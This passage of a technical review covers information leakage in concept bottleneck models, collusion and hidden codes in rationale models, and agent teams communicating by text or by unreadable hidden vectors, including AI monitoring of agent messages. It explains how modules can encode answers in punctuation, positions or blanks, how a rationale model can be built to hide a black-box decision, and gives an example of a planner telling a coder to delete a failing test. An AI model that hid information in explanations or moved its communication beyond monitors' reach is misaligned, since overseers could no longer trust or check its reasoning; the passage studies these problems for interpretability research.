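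Finally, the receiver may be too simple. As in the two-wire example, it then helps if the sender combines facts before sending them. Leakage was higher in 7 of 9 comparisons when the receiver was too simple for its task. Designers who choose a weighted sum because people can read its weights may therefore make the scores harder to interpret.

The team's advice follows from these causes:

1. Before building the model, train several receivers on the true concepts, starting with a weighted sum. If only the complex ones succeed, the simple one will encourage leakage.
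2. If none succeeds, the list is probably incomplete. Add concepts, or accept that this task doesn't suit the method.
3. Use a form of message with no more room than the labels require.
4. Choose λ by measuring leakage as well as accuracy.
5. Train an ordinary network too, to find out how much accuracy the data allow.

Language models can now suggest concepts, and models that match pictures with text can score them, so people don't have to label every example. But Parisini and colleagues warn that the receiver in such a system usually learns from the scores, as in sequential training, so it can exploit any information they contain beyond the named concepts.

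### Accurate concepts do not make a bottleneck

The usual training objective requires each score to predict its concept but doesn't penalize extra information, so a score can meet the objective while encoding the entire picture. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) conclude that the design lacks the bottleneck it is named for.

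In one test, models had to name an object's shape, but the list of concepts left out a fact they needed to do this reliably. Models that passed on only rounded concept values got about 24% right. An ordinary concept bottleneck model got 99.9% right, so most of its success came from information outside its named concepts.

Their remedy, the *minimal concept bottleneck model*, adds a third term to the loss. For yes-or-no concepts, it amounts to

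γ Σ (zᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where zᵢ is the score for concept i, and the target tᵢ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The number γ sets the strength of the penalty. A score of 2.5 for one red wing and 3.5 for another would now cost something, even though both clearly mean "red". The model also adds random noise to the scores, which blurs small differences between them. And somebody who wants to correct a concept knows what number to enter.

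The penalty worked much better on artificial pictures than on real ones. The team measured the share of uncertainty about unlisted facts that the scores removed, beyond what the true concepts already reveal. For the artificial objects, the strongest penalty reduced this share from 28.1% to zero. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the share fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%, and for birds from 3.8% to 2.4%. Concept accuracy hardly changed. The penalty can remove only what the network can separate from the concepts, and the team suggests that a more capable sender might do better.

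### What each design gains and loses

The simplest way to stop a score from carrying fine differences is to use *hard* concepts, where the model rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it on. A rounded score can't leak if it always matches the label, but it can if it is sometimes wrong. In the "or" example, a sender could report c₁ as true whenever the answer is "yes". It would be wrong about c₁ a quarter of the time, and its single bit would reveal the answer. Training the receiver independently on true concepts prevents it from learning to use such errors. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that hard scores for irrelevant concepts can also carry unintended information.

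*Concept embeddings* go the other way and give each concept more room. The sender produces two vectors for concept i, vᵢ⁺ for "present" and vᵢ⁻ for "absent", along with a probability pᵢ. The receiver gets the blend

pᵢvᵢ⁺ + (1 − pᵢ)vᵢ⁻.

A person corrects a concept by setting pᵢ to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. But the sender computes both vectors from each picture, so the selected vector can still contain a lot of information besides the concept. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which removing up to 90% of the bird concepts left such a model's accuracy essentially unchanged.

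Almudévar and colleagues tested and compared these designs. In this table, "surplus" is the share of uncertainty about unlisted facts that the sender's output removed.

| Model | Objects: surplus | Objects: correct | CIFAR-10: surplus | CIFAR-10: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 35.0% | 100.0% | 19.8% | 72.1% |
| concept bottleneck | 28.1% | 99.9% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| concept embeddings | 43.2% | 100.0% | 27.2% | 73.1% |
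| hard concepts | 28.2%, before rounding | 24.2% | 18.2%, before rounding | 68.9% |
| minimal, strongest penalty | 0.0% | 24.9% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

The hard model in the table also accounts for dependencies between concepts. On birds, its accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 77.6% for the ordinary bottleneck, 77.5% for concept embeddings and 73.5% for the minimal model. A stricter message lowers accuracy by a few points when the concepts are nearly sufficient for the task, but it can eliminate almost all accuracy when they aren't.

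Concept embeddings usually respond well to corrections, partly because their training includes random corrections. But that training can teach a model to put more information about the answer in whichever vector matches the true concept. Parisini and colleagues found this *alignment leakage* on two of their five datasets. Selecting the right vector then also gives the model a hint about the answer, so a good response to corrections doesn't show that the model uses concepts the way people do.

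A *side channel* leaves the named scores unchanged and adds a second path from the input to the receiver. The designer builds this bypass on purpose, to carry whatever the list lacks. Koh and colleagues had already warned that if somebody changes "bone spur" to "absent", the side channel may still carry information about the spur.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Labels are expensive, and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need, so real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. When a list is incomplete, the picture contains information about the answer that the concepts don't. A model has to use that information to be accurate, so its designer can only choose how the information reaches the receiver.

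Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage *benign* if it meets two conditions. Let R be the part of the message that carries the surplus.

- *Sufficiency*: R contains everything about the answer that is in the picture but not in the true concepts, so I(y; R | c) ≈ I(y; x | c).
- *Localization*: what each concept reveals about the answer is in the part of the message that a correction changes, and not scattered through the rest.

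To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, which measures the error in the answer when true values replace all the concept scores and the surplus stays unchanged. This trains the receiver on corrected concepts, as independent training does, but still gives it access to the surplus. Under idealized conditions, sufficiency follows mathematically from minimizing L_int, but localization does not. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization anyway, because networks tend to learn simple solutions and reading a concept from its own slot is simpler than storing a second copy elsewhere.

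The main experiment kept 22 of the 112 bird concepts. One model used only those, with independent training. The other also had a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers and was trained with L_int.

| | 22 concepts only | With side channel and L_int |
|---|---|---|
| Correct species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept score (50 is chance, 100 is perfect) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The second model was also more accurate across the whole range of corrections, and after some corrections it was more accurate than the first model with all 22 true concepts. Interventions can therefore work despite leakage, but without L_int, a model with such a large side channel hardly responded to corrections.

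L_int had a strong effect even without the usual concept labels. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary network with no loss for predicting concepts, but replaced the values of 22 internal units with true concept values during the extra pass. The network became responsive to corrections, and those units came to predict their concepts with a score of 80.8 on the same scale.

The effect of correcting a score also depends on where the surplus information is stored. In a harder test that used 9 of 85 animal attributes, some jointly trained models had no separate place for this information, so correcting a score overwrote the surplus stored in that score. With L_int, these models started out more accurate than the independently trained model, but the first corrections lowered their accuracy.

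The gain of almost 26 points probably overstates how much the missing concepts matter. When Parisini and colleagues gave a receiver the true values of a similarly reduced list of 22 bird concepts, it identified 83.6% of the species. Their receiver was a small neural network and Espinosa Zarlenga's was a weighted sum, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that mistaken concept scores caused much of the low accuracy in Espinosa Zarlenga's model, and that better concept detection might recover some of it without leakage.

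### Can a reader reconstruct the decision?

Critics of leakage also object that if the receiver uses information outside the concepts, a reader of the scores can't tell how it reached its decision. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts, because even without leakage a reader can't fully explain its predictions.

That reply conflates a model's accuracy with how fully its decisions can be explained. Suppose two photographs have identical scores for all 22 concepts. A model that uses only the scores must give both the same species, and a reader who has the scores and the weights can calculate which one. The answer may be wrong for one of the birds because the concept list is incomplete, but the model's decision is still fully explained. The model with the side channel can name two different species, and the concepts can't show why.

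Espinosa Zarlenga's other evidence comes from the receivers' weights. For each species, the two models' five largest weights had an average of 4.31 entries in common. Two models without leakage, trained from different random starting points, shared 4.45, and leaving out L_int reduced the overlap to 2.01. So the leaky model does give similar weight to the named concepts. But the comparison leaves out almost all of the 500 extra numbers. A weight's effect also depends on the size of the number it multiplies, and hundreds of small contributions can outweigh five large ones. The two models detect the concepts about equally well, but their accuracies differ by almost 26 points, so they must give different answers for at least a quarter of the photographs.

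Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that partial explanations are useful, and that experts often give them too. That seems right if the reader knows how partial the explanation is. But "red wings and a hooked beak" might settle one identification and contribute very little to the next, and the scores would look the same in both cases. The argument for benign leakage works for a birdwatcher who wants an accurate model that can use hints, but it doesn't address a doctor's need to know what a recommendation was based on.

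As a compromise, Almudévar and colleagues suggest that future work use their penalty to keep extra information out of the named scores and put that information in a separate variable. The decision would still be partly unexplained, but the reader could at least trust that each score represents the concept it is named after.

### Correcting a few concepts at a time

The two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee useful corrections either. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) proved that correcting a concept can do unlimited damage even when localization holds exactly and sufficiency holds as closely as one likes.

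Correcting a wrong concept score can make the model's answer wrong. Suppose half the birds have red wings, and the answer is "yes" exactly for those birds. The score for "red wings" is wrong in a random 10% of pictures, and a side channel carries a 1 in exactly those pictures. The receiver learns to flip the score whenever it sees the 1, so it is always right. The true concept determines the answer, so the side channel adds no further information about it and sufficiency holds. Removing the score removes all information about the answer, so localization holds too. But when somebody corrects a wrong score, the side channel still carries a 1, so the receiver flips the corrected score and gives the wrong answer.

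L_int discourages this by training the receiver on all the true concepts at once, but in practice people check a few scores and leave the rest. Verghese and colleagues trained models with side channels on 80 lists of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. With L_int, correcting all 50 slightly improved the average loss. Yet in 91.2% of the orders, the loss at some point rose above its level before any correction.

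Their solution is another loss, L_mono, which averages

max(0, loss after correcting one more concept − loss before)

over random sets of corrected concepts. Only corrections that make things worse add to it. It leaves the concept scores alone and adjusts the side channel and the receiver. Adding L_mono to L_int reduced the share of orders with a harmful point to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

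The remaining harm was small on average. At the worst point in an order, the loss was typically 0.0004 above its starting value, compared with 0.0054 with L_int alone. But these figures are averages over many pictures, and a doctor corrects the scores for one patient at a time. Even when the average is small, a true correction could change a right answer to a wrong one in a few cases.

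## Training a sender and a receiver together

A concept bottleneck needs people to choose and label the concepts. A *rationale model* does not, because its messages are words from the input. One module, the selector, picks some words from a text as the rationale, and another, the predictor, answers using only those words. Anyone can read the rationale, but the two modules usually train together on final answers, so the words may not inform the predictor in the way a reader would expect.

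### Which words to pass on

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) used this design to predict ratings from beer reviews. The reviews averaged about 145 words and came with the reviewers' ratings of each beer's appearance, smell, palate (how it feels in the mouth) and taste. For appearance, the selector might pass on "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", and the predictor would have to infer the reviewer's five-star rating from this phrase alone.

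For each word t of a review x, the selector sets zₜ to 1 if it selects the word and 0 if it doesn't. If y is the true rating, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and r(z, x) is the predictor's estimate from the selected words, the cost is

(r(z, x) − y)² + λ₁ Σ zₜ + λ₂ Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|.

The λ₁ term penalizes every selected word, and the λ₂ term penalizes each start or stop of the selection. A six-word phrase in the middle of a review therefore adds 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the loss, while six scattered words add 6λ₁ + 12λ₂. The selector gives each word a probability and uses these probabilities to draw a selection at random. Training lowers the average loss with the score-function estimator described earlier, without labels for which words to select.

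Lei and colleagues checked the results on 994 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3% of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. An attention model, which gives every word a weight but excludes none, scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3% on the same three aspects. The test shows that the selector found the right topic, but it doesn't show how the predictor used the words.

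The design is still in use. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) trains the same two modules on a similar objective and adds knowledge distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

Much of this design's appeal is that the predictor never receives the unselected words, so they can't contribute to its answer. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion". An attention model doesn't offer this guarantee, because a word with a small weight can still change the result. Because the predictor receives only the selected words, *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) concludes that those words must have been responsible for the classification.

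That claim is too strong, because the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector reads the whole review, so a word it leaves out can still affect which words it picks, and therefore the answer.

### A full stop as the reason

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give the example of a rationale model classifying a review of a murky, honey-coloured beer. The model correctly classified the reviewer's opinion of the beer's appearance as positive, and its rationale was a single full stop. They chose this example because it is striking, but it illustrates a general problem.

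Suppose that early in training, the selector picks full stops slightly more often from positive reviews and commas slightly more often from negative ones. The predictor learns to use this as a clue. The selector then gets a lower loss if it picks the punctuation more consistently, which makes the clue more reliable. Eventually the selector is classifying the reviews by itself and using punctuation to pass on the result. Researchers call this *collusion* or *degeneration*. A reader who is shown the full stop sees exactly what the predictor received but learns nothing about the beer.

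The selector can also signal the label through the position of the word it picks, whatever that word is. In an example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), it picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one, so the predictor can classify the review from the position alone. Choosing one word out of 145 can convey up to log₂ 145 ≈ 7.2 bits, and a positive or negative label needs only one. The length penalty favors such codes because a one-word code incurs a smaller penalty than a descriptive phrase.

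Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved a general version of this. If the input fully determines the answer, and there are no more possible answers than input features, the best solution to the joint objective selects at most one feature. They demonstrated this with L2X, a popular method that trains a selector and a predictor together. The selector passed on one pixel from a picture of a handwritten digit, and the predictor named the digit with 96% accuracy because the pixel's position indicated the answer.

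*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) defines leakage in a way that covers such cases. A selector leaks the answer if knowing that it chose certain values changes the answer's probability, compared with knowing only the values. If half the reviews are positive and nearly all contain a full stop, finding a full stop leaves the probability of "positive" at about 50%. Knowing that this selector picked the full stop raises that probability to 100%, because the selector picks full stops only from positive reviews.

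Liu and colleagues also tested how readily a predictor picks up meaningless patterns. They trained a selector on the length and continuity penalties alone, so that it passed on a random 10% of each review. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but did much worse on new ones. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same fragments, not far above guessing. They concluded that the fragments contained little real sentiment and that the first predictor had learned accidental patterns.

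The 58% may understate how much sentiment the fragments contained, because the full-text predictor had not been trained on fragments. The random selector also couldn't collude with the predictor, since it chose fragments without using the predictor's output. The experiment does show that a predictor can fit noise very well. In joint training, whatever the predictor fits also influences what the selector picks next.

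### Locked onto the worse sentence

Joint training can also get stuck on a clue that is real but not the best one available. The 2021 paper calls this *interlocking* and illustrates it with a text of two sentences, A and B, of which A is more informative. The selector can pick either sentence, and the predictor can adapt to either. Both modules have the same loss:

| | Predictor fits A | Predictor fits B |
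|---|---|---|
| Selector picks A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector picks B | 20 | 2 |

The best result is a loss of 1, with both modules using A. If both use B, the loss is 2. If only the selector then switches to A, the loss rises to 10, because the predictor is still configured for B. If only the predictor switches, the loss rises to 20. Both A–A and B–B are therefore *equilibria*, meaning that neither module can improve the result by changing on its own.

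How often would the selector have to pick A before the predictor did better by adapting to it? If it picks A with probability q, the predictor's average loss is

- q + 20(1 − q) = 20 − 19q if it fits A
- 10q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + 8q if it fits B.

Fitting A is better only if 20 − 19q < 2 + 8q, or q > 2/3. So if the selector picks the better sentence 60% of the time, the predictor still learns to fit the worse one.

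If the predictor always makes the better of these two choices, the loss is 2 at q = 0, climbs to about 7.3 at q = 2/3 and falls to 1 at q = 1. A selector that starts at q = 0.5 and follows the slope downhill ends up always picking B.

The paper proves that real rationale models have the same kind of loss. Once the predictor has adapted as well as it can, the loss is *concave* in the selector's probabilities, so mixing two ways of selecting never gives a lower loss than the weighted average of their separate losses. In the example, this is because the average loss for any fixed predictor is a straight line in q. Choosing the best predictor at each q means taking the lowest line there, and the resulting curve can only bend downwards. Its low points are therefore at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training can settle at the wrong one.

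To provoke interlocking, the team first trained a predictor on only the opening sentence of each beer review, which is usually about appearance. They then trained both modules to predict the rating for palate. When the first stage lasted 20 passes through the data, the finished model selected the opening sentence in every test review, but only 0.2% of those sentences contained the words that people had marked as the reason for the rating. The model was still right 75.6% of the time, probably because people who like how a beer looks often like other things about it.

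### Adding a predictor that sees everything

The team's remedy, *A2R* (attention-to-rationale), adds a second predictor during training. The selector gives every part of the text a weight. The ordinary predictor receives only the parts with the highest weights, while the extra one receives the whole text, scaled by the weights. If sentence A has a weight of 0.1, the extra predictor still receives some information from it, so training can raise the weight if that would reduce the loss. Under certain conditions, the extra predictor's loss is *convex*, with a single valley instead of a low point at each end.

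The bottom of that valley usually lies between the extremes because a predictor does better with some of both sentences. The weights alone would not make a faithful rationale, so A2R adds a term λD to the losses, where D measures how much the two predictors' answers differ. The ordinary predictor minimizes its own error plus λD, while the selector and the extra predictor minimize the extra predictor's error plus λD. After training, the extra predictor is no longer needed, and the exclusion guarantee applies again.

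The table compares A2R with the design of Lei and colleagues. F1, scored here out of 100, measures how well the selected words match those that people marked. In the last test, the team added a comma or full stop to the start of each review, as a clue that agreed with the rating 80% of the time.

| Test | Original: accuracy (%) | Original: F1 | A2R: accuracy (%) | A2R: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smell, 20 passes on opening sentences | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.0 | 46.3 |
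| palate, 10 passes | 77.3 | 5.5 | 82.8 | 45.5 |
| palate, 20 passes | 75.6 | 0.6 | 76.7 | 0.6 |
| palate, punctuation clue | 82.0 | 0.6 | 83.6 | 43.5 |

A2R usually escaped, but on the palate task it did not after 20 passes. A version that guided the selector with only the extra predictor also failed there, with an F1 of 2.2. The team therefore suspects that the predictor's gradients had become too small to be useful, which would be a different problem from interlocking.

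In ordinary training, without sabotage, F1 rose from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate. It hardly changed for appearance, where the team had seen no severe interlocking.

### An adversary that reads the leftover words

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* targets collusion with a third network that tries to predict the answer from the words the selector left out. The selector gets a penalty of

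max(0, L_selected − L_leftover + h),

so it must make the leftover words less useful than the selected ones by a margin h. A selector that passes on only a full stop leaves all the real evidence behind, and the adversary can use it.

When the selector picked 20% of each review, adding the adversary raised the share of human-marked words it found from 80.0% to 85.2%. The effect was larger for an "introspective" selector, which predicts the answer from the full text before choosing any words. With 10% of the words and no adversary, the model using this selector got 87.1% of its answers right, close to the 87.6% achieved with full texts. But people had marked only 68.4% of the words it selected, compared with 86.1% for the original design, because its selector had already predicted the answer and only needed to encode it. Adding the adversary raised the share of selected words that people had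 marked to 85.7% and lowered accuracy slightly to 86.2%.

On a harder set of reviews, a separate predictor that saw only the text the introspective selector left out was right 85.8% of the time, almost as often as the predictor that saw the rationale. Training with the adversary reduced this to 73.6%, so a good deal of evidence was still outside the rationale.

Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, point out a way around the adversary. The selector could pass on all the real evidence along with a code, such as the position of the first word. The leftover text would then contain nothing useful, but the predictor could still use only the code. The longer rationale would also look more convincing than the full stop did.

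### An attacker that exposes false signals

Liu and colleagues' method, *A2I*, tests the predictor instead. An extra network, the attacker, picks words from each review that make the predictor give the wrong answer. If the predictor treats a full stop as a sign of a positive review, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50–50 answer on whatever the attacker picked.

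This could also damage real evidence, since a negative review may contain some praise. Suppose the selector passes on a certain phrase from a share a of positive reviews, and the attacker finds it in a share b of negative ones. The predictor's target is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, its loss is lowest when its probability for "positive" is

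(a + 0.5b) / (a + b).

Real praise should be at least as common in positive reviews as in negative ones, so b ≤ a, the probability is at least 0.75, and the phrase keeps its meaning. But the formula also gives 0.75 for a full stop that appears in every review, so the attack doesn't entirely remove the false signal. It makes that signal less rewarding than a phrase that seldom occurs in negative reviews, for which the probability can be close to 1.

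With about 10% of the words selected, A2I raised F1 from 48.8 to 57.8 for beer appearance and from 33.5 to 47.1 for hotel service. Accuracy rose from 79.7% to 82.8% for beer appearance and fell from 97.5% to 97.0% for hotel service. The text experiments used a single random seed, though the improvement appeared across nine combinations of beer aspect and rationale length.

F1 mainly shows that the rationales look more like what people would choose. The attacks are better evidence about what the predictor uses. They succeeded very often against the original model, but about half the time after A2I training, which is no better than chance for a two-way choice.

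### What a blank can mean

In many models, the selector replaces each unselected feature with a fixed value such as 0, and the predictor can treat this blank as a message. Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, give the example of a café whose profits depend on hot drinks in cold weather and iced drinks in warm weather. The temperature matters every day, but the selector can blank it out on every warm day, and the predictor can learn that a blank means "warm". The explanation then wrongly implies that the temperature didn't matter on those days.

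Jethani and colleagues describe a medical version. In patients with chest pain, an abnormal result for troponin, a sign of heart injury, may mean a heart scan is the best guide to the risk of death, while a normal result may make a chest x-ray more useful. If the selector sends the predictor the scan for some patients and the x-ray for others, the predictor can infer the troponin result without receiving it. A doctor reading the rationale wouldn't learn that troponin affected the prediction.

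Their remedy, REAL-X, first trains the predictor on random selections of features, independent of the input and the answer. The pattern of blanks therefore carries no information, so the predictor can't learn a code from it. The selector then learns to choose features for this predictor. Ellinson and colleagues object that the predictor must handle every possible selection, and the number of selections doubles with each feature, exceeding a million with twenty features.

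Hide&Seek keeps joint training but replaces the blanks with ordinary-looking values. For feature j, the predictor receives

zⱼ = mⱼxⱼ + (1 − mⱼ)x̂ⱼ,

where xⱼ is the true value, x̂ⱼ is a value of the same feature drawn at random from the data, and mⱼ is a number between 0 and 1 that the selector chooses. If the selector hides today's temperature, the predictor gets another day's temperature instead of a telltale zero. The predictor might still notice unlikely combinations, such as a hot day with record sales of hot chocolate, but the team found no leakage of this kind in its experiments, even with highly correlated features.

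The drawback is that the strict exclusion guarantee no longer holds, because some of the true value still gets through unless mⱼ is exactly 0. The experiments also used tables of numbers, pictures of digits and genetic data, and random replacement may work less well for words, which depend heavily on their neighbours.

### A selector that has already decided

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg call a rationale a *Trojan explanation* if it carries information in a way its reader wouldn't expect, such as through the position of the words or the number of commas. To test whether this could happen in practice, they trained a separate classifier to predict a model's decisions from the positions of the selected words alone. On film reviews, it was right 69% of the time for the design of Lei and colleagues, compared with 50% by chance. For a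 model whose selector and predictor were trained separately, it was right 54% of the time. This shows that the information was available to the predictors but, as Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, doesn't prove that they used it.

Their other objection applies even if the predictor reads the words exactly as a person would. In an invented example, a reviewer calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it's so short. The selector has learned to choose the kind of words people choose, but also that "Iran" tends to occur in negative reviews. It picks "disappointed" *because* it has already inferred a negative answer from "Iran". The predictor then sees "disappointed" and answers "negative". Had the film been about Hawaii, the selector would have picked something else and the answer would have been "positive".

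Jacovi and Goldberg call this a *dominant selector*. The exclusion guarantee holds, since the predictor never saw "Iran", yet "Iran" determined the answer. Most of the remedies would not help. "Disappointed" is a negative word, so a separately trained predictor would also treat it as one, and A2I would do little to discourage its selection. The adversary might detect "Iran" among the leftover words, but the selector could prevent this by passing on both words, and the reader still wouldn't know which had come first in the selector's decision.

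Zheng and colleagues show how to build such a model deliberately:

1. Train an ordinary black-box classifier on full texts.
2. Build a selector that runs this classifier, then picks the three most positive words if the result is positive or the three most negative if it is negative.
3. Train a predictor to recover the classifier's result from those three words.
4. Train a single network to imitate the selector, so that the separate classifier disappears from view.

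The result looks like any other rationale model and its rationales seem sensible, but the decision still comes from a process that nobody can inspect. Ordinary joint training could produce the same arrangement unintentionally. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a rationale isn't an explanation unless people also understand how the selector chose it.

They then tested how predictable real selectors are. In sentences from film reviews, they replaced one word with a near-synonym, such as "story" with "narrative", and kept only the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. The rationale still changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for another. In the less stable model, over 70% of the changes involved words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten of the models' decisions, then tried to match rationales to the original and reworded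 sentences. They got 45 out of 80 right, and guessing would give about 40.

These results show that the selectors were hard to understand, but not that they had decided first, because a selector that was only searching for evidence could be just as erratic.

### Choosing the words after the decision

Jacovi and Goldberg propose accepting that the decision comes first and building the model that way. In *predict-select-verify*, the predictor first produces an answer from the full text. The selector then picks out words that support that answer, and the predictor runs again on those words alone. The words count as a rationale only if the answer stays the same.

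The selector can no longer influence the decision, so it can't pass on a decision of its own through the text it selects. Accuracy doesn't drop either, because the answer comes from the full text. Selecting first often reduces accuracy. In results that Jacovi and Goldberg collected, the design of Lei and colleagues made 22% more errors on film reviews and 38% more on beer reviews than comparable models that read the full text.

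Many selections could pass the check, so they suggest choosing words that explain why the model chose one answer over another. One model classified a news story about a flaw in Siemens mobile phones as science and technology, when the correct category was business. Given only the body of the story, the model answered "business". Adding any one of three fragments from the headline, such as "Siemens" or "Users", changed the answer to "science and technology". A developer could use this to find out which words caused the error.

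Zheng and colleagues object that a predictor trained on complete sentences may give arbitrary answers when most of the words are missing. This is a serious problem for an ordinary predictor, but less so for Jacovi and Goldberg's, because they started from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, and included randomly masked texts when they trained it for the task. Testing would still be needed to show how reliable its answers are on very short selections.

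The Iran example reveals a bigger limitation. Suppose the predictor reads the full review and answers "negative" because of "Iran". The selector picks "disappointed", the predictor answers "negative" again given only that word, and the rationale passes the check. This shows that "disappointed" is enough to produce that answer, but not that it was the reason for the answer on the full review, so the reader still doesn't know why the predictor gave it. Jacovi and Goldberg don't claim that the selected words include everything the predictor used. To find out whether the film's subject pushed the answer toward "negative", a reader would need to change "Iran" in the full review and run the predictor again.

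Predict-select-verify also loses the exclusion guarantee, since the predictor has read every word. Because the decision is complete before the selector runs, the rationale is no longer a message in the sense used here but a post hoc explanation with a useful check.

Zheng and colleagues would keep the selection before the decision and make the selector understandable. Jacovi and Goldberg see one way to make that order work. The selector would summarize the text without access to the final task, so it would have no answer to pass on. They knew of no model that did this. Such a selector would also have to guess which details the predictor would need, and a general summary of a beer review might well leave out the colour.

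## Connecting language models by text or by hidden vectors

A rationale can contain only words from the input. If every module is a language model, the sender can write any message, and the receiver can already process English. Nobody has to choose concepts, label examples or teach the modules a new code. Language models can also exchange their internal vectors, which is often faster, but people can't read these vectors.

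In 2023, Mingchen Zhuge, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues described "natural language-based societies of mind", named after Marvin Minsky's idea of a mind as a society of simple parts. In one example, language models that couldn't process images sent questions about a picture to vision models, then combined the replies into an answer.

Current agent teams work in a similar way. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) describes a typical team in which a planner proposes a strategy, a critic comments on it and a coder edits it, all in English. The modules can be copies of one model with different instructions.

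### What a person gains from text

Suppose the planner sends the coder a message to delete a test that keeps failing. A person who reads the message can see which module sent it and stop the coder before it acts. They can also edit the message, or replace the critic with a person or another company's model, because all of them can communicate in text. Liu points out that the messages also serve as a log for audits and debugging.

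The reader is often another AI model. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the usual practice of having one model review another's actions and the text it uses to plan them. Such monitoring can detect mistakes, attempts at unauthorized actions, and unapproved strategies, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026).

Text is slow, however, because the sender has to produce it one token at a time and the receiver then has to process every token again. Text can also omit information. If the planner's internal state assigns 60% probability to looking in the drawer and 40% to looking on the shelf, the message "look in the drawer" leaves out the second option.

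### How much can a vector hold?

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000 ≈ 17 bits. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, nearly 3,900 times as much. By this arithmetic, one vector could replace several pages of text.

But these figures are upper limits. To convey 65,536 bits, the sender would have to use every possible pattern of bits equally often, and the receiver would have to distinguish them all. Ordinary training doesn't produce such a code. Text doesn't reach its limit either, since people and models use some words far more often than others.

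The text the sender has read also sets a tighter limit. The sender calculates its vector h from this text x, so h = f(x), and a calculation can't add information about the outside world. If x is 200 tokens long, h can carry at most 200 × 17 = 3,400 bits about x, however many numbers h contains. If the receiver has read x too, a copy of the sender could recompute h from x. The vector can still be very useful, just as the product of two long numbers is useful to somebody who has both numbers but hasn't multiplied them.

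The best argument for vectors is that they pass on computation the sender has already done, in a form the receiver can use. Liu compares 18 systems that do this, which send three main kinds of message. Some send *embeddings*, the vectors a model uses to represent tokens at its input. Others send *hidden states*, the vectors its layers produce. Others send the *key-value cache*, which stores results from every layer for every token, so the receiver can continue as if it had read the sender's text.

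CIPHER, from 2023, is an example of the first kind. It averages the embeddings of possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so one position in a message can be 60% "drawer" and 40% "shelf". *HyLaT* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that this made little difference without further training. Averaged over eight sets of questions, CIPHER got 49.8% right and ordinary text got 49.5%.

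### Interlat: sending the hidden states

In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) connected a planner to an actor using only hidden states. Their system, Interlat, had to complete tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household, within 20 steps.

1. The planner reads the task and generates a plan. Just before it produces each token, its last layer computes a hidden state hᵢ.
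2. The system collects these vectors as H = [h₁, h₂, …, h_L], one for each token of the plan.
3. An *adapter*, a small network with an attention layer and a projection, rescales the vectors and converts them into a form the actor can use.
4. The actor receives the task in words, then a start marker, the converted vectors and an end marker. It never receives the text of the plan.
5. The actor chooses its actions.

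The actor doesn't know how to use these vectors at first, and the task alone may be enough for it to get by. Its training loss is therefore

L = L_task + λ_S L_sep + λ_A L_align.

L_task measures errors in the actor's output. L_sep falls as the actor's predictions with the right message diverge from its predictions with a message from another task, which discourages the actor from ignoring the message. The actor could also lower L_sep by producing strange words, so L_align keeps its predictions close to those it would make with the written plan. Training also replaces a varying share of the early vectors with the embeddings of the plan's words, so that the actor starts with some familiar input.

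Success on familiar tasks was 70.5% with the full method, but fell to 33.1% without the mixture of words and vectors and to 4.1% without the adapter.

The next table gives success rates for an actor based on Qwen2.5, an open language model with 7 billion weights.

| Message | Familiar tasks (%) | New tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 62.1 | 62.2 |
| written plan | 64.3 | 62.4 |
| all the vectors | 70.5 | 65.4 |
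| eight vectors, after further training | 66.4 | 60.5 |

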